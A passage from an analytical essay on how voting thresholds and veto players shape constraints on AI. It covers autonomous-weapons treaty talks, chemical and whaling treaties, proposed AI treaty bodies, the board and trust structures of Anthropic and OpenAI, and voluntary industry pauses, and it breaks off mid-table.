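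On Monday 16 November 2026, Russia blocked the conference's agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the EU speak. Russia did something similar in 2024, refusing to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, and members had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2026 conference never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. When every procedural decision also needs consensus, each one is a veto point, and one country can keep a five-day conference from discussing weapons at all.

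Schialer's proposal still had the support of a clear majority early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes what happened to the proposal's wording.

| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
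| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. By 2:00 the majority had given up any commitment to a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed.

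The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Under consensus, a delegate without instructions can block a decision as effectively as one ordered to oppose it.

### Who was the least enthusiastic party?

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report in which diplomats said that Russia was filibustering in bad faith while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Russia was the pivotal member in the last hours. One objection was enough to block consensus, so it is unknown whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had given way.

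Other reluctant governments could express support for a protocol, expecting Russia to block it and take the blame. According to the same summary, European and NATO states expressed support for a protocol, or at least willingness to accept one, yet Britain, France and Germany were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. An assessor therefore can't assume that every country that stayed quiet would vote yes under majority voting.

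Under the final mandate, the expert group has ten days of meetings a year and is due to report in 2028. It will also recommend whether members should adopt the document as a binding protocol. The group must agree on that recommendation by consensus, so Russia and the United States can still block it.

Supporters did get a stronger mandate. The previous one, which CCW (2025) reproduces, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The group will now write the document itself, starting from elements that the conference formally endorsed. These call for human command and control, limits on where and for how long a system operates, and, where feasible, a way to switch it off. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but admitted that people could take a more negative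 view.

Any member of the majority could have vetoed the weak mandate, and Stop Killer Robots had urged them to block anything short of a protocol. They accepted it because the expert group's old mandate was running out, and without a decision the talks would have stopped. Most opponents of a protocol could accept an end to the talks, so its supporters could have bargained harder only if they had been ready to negotiate somewhere else.

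### Keeping reluctant powers in, or leaving without them

Supporters of consensus argue that a weapons treaty is of little use without the countries that have the weapons. At the expert group's final session, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the discussions were most productive within the CCW and "on the basis of consensus". Japan made a similar argument in 2024, saying that countries with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

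Consensus can also produce a real ban. In 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites as a successful ban on a weapon before its use became widespread. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol. But few armies depended on such lasers, so even the least enthusiastic party was not very reluctant to agree. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already reaching the battlefield. The CCW has not adopted a protocol on any weapon since 2003.

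The landmine treaty was negotiated under rules that did not require consensus. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban. The rules at the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by two-thirds of those voting, so no single country had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay, did not get them, and stayed out. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty, and more than 160 eventually joined.

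Russia and China did not join either. Even so, open trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended, which suggests that a treaty can affect countries that never join it. This may also be why Russia blocked a protocol instead of just declining to ratify it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the landmine treaty's weakness obvious. Some members were willing to give up mines only while they felt safe from neighbours outside the treaty. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave. All five border Russia, which had kept its mines.

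Countries that want rules on autonomous weapons could try something similar in the General Assembly or at a separate conference. The CCW also has a little-used procedure. Stop Killer Robots reads Article 8 of the convention as requiring the UN Secretary-General to call a negotiating conference if a majority of members, or 65 of the 128, agree to it. The 66 members that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text would be enough. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus, so Russia could argue that it could still veto a protocol at the conference.

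Going ahead with a treaty without the reluctant powers is harder to justify for constraints on training dangerous AI models than it was for mines. Each country that gave up mines laid fewer of them, whatever other countries did. If a few countries train all the most dangerous models, a treaty among the others constrains almost nobody. It could still matter if its members supplied chips, data centres or customers that the holdouts needed.

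### Two chemicals treaties, one fortnight

Consensus and majority voting are easiest to compare where similar governments use both. Two treaties on hazardous chemicals nearly meet that condition. Their members met back to back in Geneva in May 2015, and many of the same countries attended both meetings.

The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept a listed chemical. Members add chemicals to the list by consensus. The convention's scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, and members first considered the proposal in 2006. A few countries that mined or used it refused. Canada objected for years, and Russia and Kazakhstan continued to object later. Members failed to list chrysotile in 2015, as they had at earlier meetings, and it was still unlisted after the 2025 meeting.

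The Stockholm Convention commits its members to eliminate or restrict toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. Members also try for consensus, but if that fails, three-quarters of those voting can add a chemical. In 2015 India objected to listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and members voted 94 to 2, with 8 abstentions, to list it. Under the Rotterdam rule, India's objection alone could have blocked the listing.

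The treaties have different tasks, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule. A Rotterdam listing should be easier to agree to than a Stockholm one because it gives importers a say and does not ban anything. But chrysotile was still a large export industry, while many of the chemicals listed under the Stockholm Convention had already lost much of their market.

The treaties also differ in whom a listing binds. A Rotterdam listing applies to every member. Under the Stockholm Convention, a member can opt out of a new listing within a year, and some members, including India, have reserved the right to be bound only by listings they ratify. India therefore did not have to stop using pentachlorophenol after it lost the vote. Governments may have accepted majority voting in the Stockholm Convention because they could avoid being bound by the result.

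In 2023 several members of the Rotterdam Convention, including Switzerland and Australia, proposed a second list for chemicals that a few countries were blocking. Members could add a chemical to this list with the support of three-quarters of those voting. As a last resort, the same majority can amend the convention itself, so the objectors could not necessarily stop the proposal. But the amendment would bind only the countries that accepted it.

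### Binding every member by two-thirds

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further than either. If members can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can *adjust* the phase-out schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted no, and none can opt out without leaving the treaty.

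Besides a two-thirds majority, the original text required the countries in favour to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 members replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities among developed and developing countries. Suppose 50 developed and 140 developing countries vote. An adjustment then needs 127 votes in all, including at least 26 from developed countries and 71 from developing ones. As few as 25 developed countries, or 13% of those voting, can therefore block it.

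Members have never used the two-thirds rule and have adopted every adjustment by consensus, including those in 1990 and 1992 that brought forward the end of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to negotiate for better terms. No one can tell from the records how often this happened, as with the EU ministers who avoid voting no.

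The treaty also had advantages unrelated to voting. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries for the extra costs of switching, so governments weren't judging each measure only on its own merits, as Underdal's law assumes they do. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which made refusing to join expensive.

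Adjustments can't add new chemicals. That requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could copy this division. Members could lower the amount of computation above which a company needs permission to train a model by a two-thirds vote, while a ban on a new type of system would need ratification. The drafters could also copy the 1987 rule by requiring the countries in favour to have half of the members' AI computing power. That would probably give the United States a veto.

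### The whaling ban that outlived its majority

The International Whaling Commission can set catch limits only with a three-quarters majority of the members voting yes or no. In July 1982, its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set the limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 yes or no votes, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had voted no.

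Campaigners had prepared for this vote by encouraging countries that did not hunt whales to join. Japan later encouraged countries sympathetic to whaling to join, and critics accused it of buying their support with aid. In 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force and needed only a simple majority, whereas lifting the moratorium would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

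| Vote | For | Against | Needed to change the catch limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, to impose the moratorium | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2006, to declare it unnecessary | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018, on Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 |

The three-quarters rule nearly stopped the moratorium in 1982, but it protected the moratorium when support fell to about half. The drafters also helped by requiring the commission to review the zero limits by 1990 instead of letting them expire, so the limits would stay in force until three-quarters voted for new ones. If the moratorium had expired in 2006, its supporters would have needed 49 votes to renew it, and they had 32.

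By 2018 opponents of whaling had a majority again. Japan's plan that year would also have lowered the voting threshold for changing catch limits. After losing the vote, Japan announced that it would leave the commission, and it resumed commercial whaling in July 2019. It now hunts in its own waters and has ended the Antarctic hunt it had justified as scientific research, so its departure did not increase whaling everywhere.

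Other countries did not have to leave, because a member that objects to a new catch limit within 90 days isn't bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982 and has hunted commercially under that objection since 1993. The high threshold therefore kept the moratorium in the rules for decades, but not every whaling country had to obey it.

An AI treaty could face the same difficulty with larger stakes. If two-thirds of members could keep a training halt in place over the objections of the country with the most advanced AI companies, that country might leave. A long notice period for withdrawal would give the others time to respond. The threat to leave would be weaker if leaving meant losing something valuable, such as access to other members' chips.

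| Change | Votes needed if there is no consensus | Can a member that objects stay in and avoid the change? |
|---|---|---|
| New CCW protocol | Cannot pass | Yes, by not joining the protocol |
| Rotterdam listing | Cannot pass | No |
| Stockholm listing | Three-quarters | Yes |
| Montreal adjustment | Two-thirds, with majorities of developed and developing countries | No |
| Whaling catch limit | Three-quarters | Yes, by objecting within 90 days |

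Members of the CCW can block a protocol or decline to join it. The veto is hard to defend as a safeguard for sovereignty, because declining to join already protects a country from rules it dislikes. The veto does serve a country that doesn't want the rule to exist for others either.

### Do majority rules produce more decisions?

Case studies like these favour famous treaties. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Thomas Sommerer and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader sample of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. It measures how fast each organisation's output of decisions grew from year to year, so that one doesn't count as more productive than another just because it publishes more routine decisions.

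Organisations that made more use of majority voting tended to perform better. The researchers also found that the effect of one institutional rule depended on the others. For example, giving outside groups such as charities and companies access to an organisation helped more where members could outvote one another.

This supports the idea that consensus slows organisations down, but it doesn't show that majority voting produces stricter rules. Bauer and colleagues' objection to counting laws applies here too, since one binding ban can matter more than fifty recommendations. Governments also choose the voting rule, and they may allow majority voting mainly where they already expect to agree.

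### The rules in proposed AI treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but leaves them much freedom over how to apply this to companies. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so each new party adds a veto and makes the convention harder to strengthen.

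Requiring consensus to change a treaty matters less for general principles than it would for a numerical limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would cap the computation companies may use to train a model. If every member had to agree before the cap could be lowered to account for better training methods, the country whose companies had gained most from those methods could block the change. The vote on lowering the cap may therefore matter more in the long run than the vote on the original number.

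In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency's 35-member board takes most decisions by simple majority. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The board can't impose sanctions. The Security Council can, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. An AI agency built this way could find by majority vote that the United States or China had broken the rules, but that country could veto any penalty.

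The United States tried to avoid this problem in 1946 with the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have removed the veto over punishing violations. The Soviet Union expected to be in the minority and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. A country that can block an agreement has little reason to accept one that would leave it unable to block later decisions against it.

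Other proposals would have governments build advanced AI together. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran communications satellites and weighted its members' votes by how much they invested. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the American member started with 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus another 12.5 points, or 73.5%. The United States could therefore block any important decision but needed some partners' support to pass one.

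A permanent agreement replaced this one in 1973. Important decisions then needed the support of either at least four members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three members, whatever their shares. Like the EU's four-state rule, the second option stopped a few large members from blocking a decision by themselves.

In a joint AI project, the effect of such a rule depends on whether training goes ahead by default. Suppose the 1964 shares and threshold apply, and the project is about to train a more powerful model. If training goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, the United States alone can block a pause that every other partner wants. If each training run needs approval, partners who together hold more than 26.5% of the votes can stop it.

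## Judging an AI company: boards, trusts and charter supermajorities

Private companies, not governments sharing a project, train the most advanced AI models. A company can halt one of its own models within hours, without waiting for a legislature or a treaty conference. Whether it will do so depends on who makes three decisions:

- **Halting a model.** Managers usually decide this, and the board of directors can overrule them.
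- **Replacing directors.** This belongs to whoever holds the shares that elect them.
- **Amending the charter**, the founding document that gives shareholders and safety overseers their powers. This usually takes the board and the shareholders together, and sometimes a supermajority.

A board normally decides by simple majority. Under the default rule in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a majority of the directors must be present, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, halting a model therefore takes four votes if every director attends, but only three if four attend.

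The same number of directors that imposes a halt can lift it at the next meeting. A charter might require a two-thirds vote to abolish a safety committee, but that does not protect a testing rule that four directors can repeal. Supermajorities in company charters therefore mostly protect the overseers, not any particular safety measure. Anthropic, for example, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards required for its models, several times since 2023. Under the 2024 version, the board approves changes after consulting an outside trust, with no supermajority required.

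### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies file before such a sale, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
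| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their Class N shares give them no vote in either election.

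Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic are supposed to run the trust, though one seat was vacant at the time of the listing. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. If they also choose directors by majority, they need three votes whether there are four trustees or five, so the vacancy raises the required share from 60% to 75%.

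The founders control their share by majority, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. They form a council of seven with a threshold of four, so the pivotal member is the fourth most supportive founder. Their combined ownership is very small compared with their votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, so all seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and would keep the 50.1% after doing so.

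If no majority of the founders agrees, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of the founder share's votes, and the result is the same as if the founder share did not exist. Ordinary investors matter only when the founders are divided. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that even then the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has some extra influence, because he votes the shares of two charities under agreements they can't revoke.

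### Can the trust halt a model?

The trust can't order a halt itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors, who supervise the managers.

It is less clear whether managers must ask the directors before releasing a dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to do so. If they need not ask, the model will be released unless the board learns of the danger and acts in time. The board has a safety and risk committee, which may help it learn sooner.

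Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German from shortly before the filing, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but the trust could do so only indirectly. The trustees would have to agree among themselves, then persuade or replace their directors, who would have to win a vote and get the managers to obey it. Each step is a veto point and takes time.

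If the three directors elected through the general vote all oppose halting a model, the board will halt it only if all four of the trust's directors vote to do so. The trust therefore needs unanimity among its appointees even though it has a majority of the seats, which makes the most reluctant of the four pivotal.

An empty seat makes the problem worse because it allows tied votes. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who read the charter then in force. That charter let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have decided if the trust's three directors had voted for a halt and the other three against.

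Zinner also reports that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could again have only three of six directors. An assessor should therefore check how many seats are filled, and whether the tie-breaking rule still applies, before treating the trust's four of seven seats as a majority.

### When the founders' control ends

A founder can lose membership of the company that holds the Class F share by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share lapses if fewer than three founders or their successors remain as members for 90 days.

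Control could become much more concentrated before that point. The remaining founders still direct the whole 50.1% by majority, so if only three were left, two of them could decide every general vote.

When the founder share lapses, ordinary shareholders will gradually gain the power to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. An investor who wanted to end Anthropic's safety policies could not replace the whole board at one annual meeting, and the trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still choose most directors.

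### Who can override the trust?

The founders' 50.1% is a share of the general vote, so it does not by itself let them remove the trust's directors or abolish the trust. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E shares carry no claim on profits, and Popular AI says they carry votes on specified protections.

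The first veto player is the founders' company, where four people are enough, and the second is the workforce. Public investors are not part of that combination.

The charter and the trust agreement, both of which Anthropic filed with the S-1, set the exact vote. Someone advising on the trust's strength should check both the percentage and what it is a percentage of. As a hypothetical example, if an override needed two-thirds of all Class E votes and a quarter of employees did not vote, supporters would need 89% of the employees who did.

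Who can propose an override matters as well as how many votes it needs, because under Delaware law a board normally has to approve a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, so if an override had to start with the board, the directors it elected could refuse to propose one that the trustees opposed. In Anthropic's pre-listing charter, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. He inferred that any way to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret at the time.

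Giving employees a vote has an uncertain effect on safety. Many of them chose Anthropic because of its stated mission, and they know more about its models than outside investors do. But they also own shares whose value may fall if the trust halts a product. The company takes Class E shares away from anyone who joins a competitor, so an employee who resigns over a dangerous model and goes to a rival loses the vote. Rivals' staff shouldn't vote on Anthropic's oversight, but the rule leaves the decision to those who stayed.

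### A threshold that rose with the trust's power

In 2023 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and the required supermajorities increased as the trust gained seats. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the charter sets out the details under the name "Transfer Approval Threshold".

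A threshold that rises over time suits an untested kind of institution. Suppose abolishing a trust takes two-thirds of shareholder votes in its first years and 80% later. Shareholders with 75% of the votes could abolish it early on, when it may turn out to have a serious flaw, but not once it is established. The drawback is that the trust is easiest to abolish while its founders and investors are still finding out whether they object to being overruled.

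Critics thought this made the trust weak. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. After reading the charter, the same critic said that all of these concerns remained in some form, but that it was slightly good news to have found nothing worse. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still called the investors' power to end the trust a "kill switch", although it also reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's.

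Defenders of the trust instead compare Anthropic with an ordinary company, where shareholders can replace every director who puts safety before profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company is a *public benefit corporation*, whose directors may legally weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. But directors might not use that permission, and ordinary shareholders could still vote out those who did. The trust is meant to supply directors who will use it and to protect them afterwards.

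Both sides are partly right, and the listing has changed what they disagree about. Anthropic answered much of the complaint about secrecy by filing the trust agreement. Outside investors now look like less of a threat to the trust, because the founders hold most of the general vote and the largest business partners have no vote. But the founders look like more of a threat, because they need only the employees' support to overrule the trust.

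The trust's powers are easier to judge than how it would behave in a dispute. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders helped to choose the first trustees. At the listing, the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body suited to good governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the trust might stop a fraud or a reckless merger but defer to the founders on whether a model is too dangerous to train.

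### Charters that nobody can change

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special share for its founders. The shareholders agreed before the listing. A private company with a few large investors can ask each of them, but once thousands of people own the shares, amending a charter can be hard even when hardly anyone objects.

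The law professor Scott Hirst studied how this happens in *Frozen Charters* (2017). Most American investors hold shares through brokers, who vote as the investor instructs, but many investors send no instructions. Until 2012, the New York Stock Exchange let brokers vote those shares on many governance proposals the company's board supported, and they usually voted yes. The exchange stopped this to protect investors from having others vote for them.

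Many charters require a supermajority of all shares to amend important provisions, so an unvoted share counts against the change. Hirst found that dozens of amendments failed after 2012 even though the board and an overwhelming majority of voting shareholders supported them. He estimated that the charters of hundreds of other companies had become frozen in the same way.

Suppose an amendment needs the support of 80% of all shares. Investors send voting instructions for 82% of the shares, and 95% of those votes are in favour. That is 77.9% of all shares, so the amendment fails. If brokers could have voted another 10% of all shares in favour, it would have passed with 87.9%.

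After a stock exchange changed how brokers treated investors who gave no voting instructions, many companies could no longer meet an 80% threshold they used to meet, even though nobody had raised it. This is the same difference between counting votes cast and counting all members that arises in a council of 100, on a much larger scale.

A charter that is hard to amend protects the powers it already gives a safety overseer, but makes it difficult to add powers the overseer still needs. It also makes policy drift hard to correct, for example when a computing limit written into the charter goes out of date. At Anthropic, the founders can always cast their 50.1%, so low turnout is unlikely to defeat an ordinary proposal they support. Low turnout could matter more in a vote of the employees, or after the founder share lapses.

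### OpenAI's board wins a vote and loses the company

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and investors had no power to elect or remove its members. It had six directors, including Altman, and the votes of four were enough under the rules to remove him.

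Four days later, Altman had agreed to return. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. One of the four directors who had voted against Altman signed it too. Three of the four then left the board.

The employees and Microsoft had no formal vote, but they had a veto in practice because they could move most of what the board controlled elsewhere. In the spatial model, the directors had compared OpenAI without Altman to OpenAI with him. The letter changed the first option to an OpenAI with hardly any staff, and the board no longer had a majority for that. Employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares was pending when the board acted.

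Anyone counting directors' votes on an AI constraint should therefore ask who could undo the result by leaving, and where they would go. A threat to leave is strongest when a rival will hire everyone at once, and it would be weaker if all the leading companies were under the same constraint.

The episode is poor evidence about how staff would treat a safety decision, though. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, and the board never gave employees a detailed explanation. Staff might have supported directors who halted a particular model and published test results showing why. They might also help enforce a constraint by refusing to work on a model they thought was unsafe.

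### What OpenAI's foundation and safety committee can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation but can appoint and remove all of its directors. This gives the foundation more power over the board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then require changes, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general explicitly gives the committee this authority.

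This is a real veto over releases, and it is clearer than anything in Anthropic's arrangements. But if the committee does nothing, because its members are busy, divided or badly informed, the chief executive's decision stands. If every release required the committee's approval, its inaction would instead keep a model off the market.

The foundation's directors may not want to use the veto either. Many of them also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." If the same people control both bodies, the second adds little, just as a second chamber blocks nothing if its middle member agrees with the first chamber. OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher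 who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

The committee's authority depends on an agreement with the attorney general, which OpenAI can't change by a vote alone. The attorney general is therefore a veto player outside the company whom shareholders can't outvote. But voters elect attorneys general, and a later one may be more willing to compromise. A critic quoted by Fortune expected that OpenAI might ask to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

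### A company with one voter

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, has a simpler structure. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns less than 15% of the shares but has more than half the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. For example, a founder with 14 of 100 such shares would have 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%, if the other 86 shares carried one vote each.

One person can therefore elect the whole board, and directors who halted a model against his wishes could lose their seats. If he wanted to halt it himself, no shareholder could stop him. Under founder control, a safety constraint depends on one person's opinion. Anthropic's founder share protects managers from investors in a similar way, but directing that share takes four people, and they can't remove the trust's directors.

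Meta's shareholders can propose safety measures and be voted down. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, according to Ya Libnan, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Courts and regulators can constrain a company when its shareholders can't, though often only after the harm has happened.

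### When companies try to slow down together

A company that halts a model alone may only let its competitors overtake it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

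Companies therefore make their larger promises conditional on what other companies do. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own, but would do most of the rest only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay goes a little beyond that reading. Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only when they can show that their safeguards are adequate.

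If every company will slow down only when all the others do, each has a veto. If there are five companies and each is independently 80% likely to agree, the chance that all five agree is 33%. Under Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, their agreement can then go no further than the least willing company will accept. If the longest pauses they would accept are one, three, six, nine and twelve months, a pause that includes all five can last only one month.

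Leaving out the most reluctant company would allow a three-month pause, but only if the others could tolerate a competitor that kept going, which depends on how far behind it is. A company can defeat a three-month pause by refusing to join if it is a month behind, but not if it would need a year to catch up. Better chips or stolen model weights could give a veto to a company that does not have one today.

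Companies can also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the subject, but objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards training methods that it does not capture. These objections are substantial, but a company that wants to avoid a limit without openly opposing it can always ask for a better measure, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether the concern is honest.

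An agreement between companies is much easier to end than to make. A voluntary pause requires every company to agree before it starts, but any one of them can end it by resuming training, because the others then lose their reason to wait. A high threshold normally protects a constraint after adoption, but here it only makes adoption harder.

A contract with penalties would make leaving more expensive. A law that applied the agreed limit to everyone would do the same, and would also cover companies that never joined. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, so the companies might need a government's permission to make a binding deal. That government would be another veto player, but it could also enforce the deal.

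### What it takes to impose, keep and remove a constraint

| Constraint | To impose it | To keep it | To remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt to one model at Anthropic | Management, or a majority of the directors voting | Enough directors who still support it | Management if it imposed the halt itself, otherwise a board majority |
| A halt to a release at OpenAI | The chief executive or the safety committee | A committee willing to resist the chief executive | Whoever imposed it |
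| The Anthropic trust's power to elect directors | Already in the charter | Trustees who use it, and founders or employees who won't join an override | The founders and employees together |
| The OpenAI committee's power to halt releases | Already in the agreement with California | An attorney general who insists on it | OpenAI, with the attorney general's consent |
| A joint pause by several companies | Every company that could otherwise overtake the rest | All of them | Any one of them, by resuming |

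The first two constraints are the easiest to adopt but also the easiest to lose. A halt can end if the board changes its mind, someone replaces the directors, or staff threaten to leave. To make a halt last, a company could write into its charter that resuming takes more votes than halting (an asymmetric threshold). It could also give the decision to people whom the managers can't replace.

Neither measure would help if the overseers didn't know what the company was training. A trustee or committee member needs test results before a release, staff who can interpret them, and the right to hear directly from employees. At both companies, managers control most of that information, so they can sometimes prevent a vote they would lose.

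## Choosing a threshold for imposing and lifting constraints

A charter, law or treaty that makes a halt harder to lift than to impose has to state how many votes each step takes. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, offers a way to choose these numbers. Each member of a group expects some harm from being outvoted and expects to spend time and effort reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the threshold rises and disappears under unanimity. The expected time and effort grow with the threshold, and grow fastest near unanimity, because a member whose vote is indispensable can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these two burdens.

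Suppose nine governments are setting up an AI treaty body, and one of them makes these estimates:

| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 7 | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 9 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

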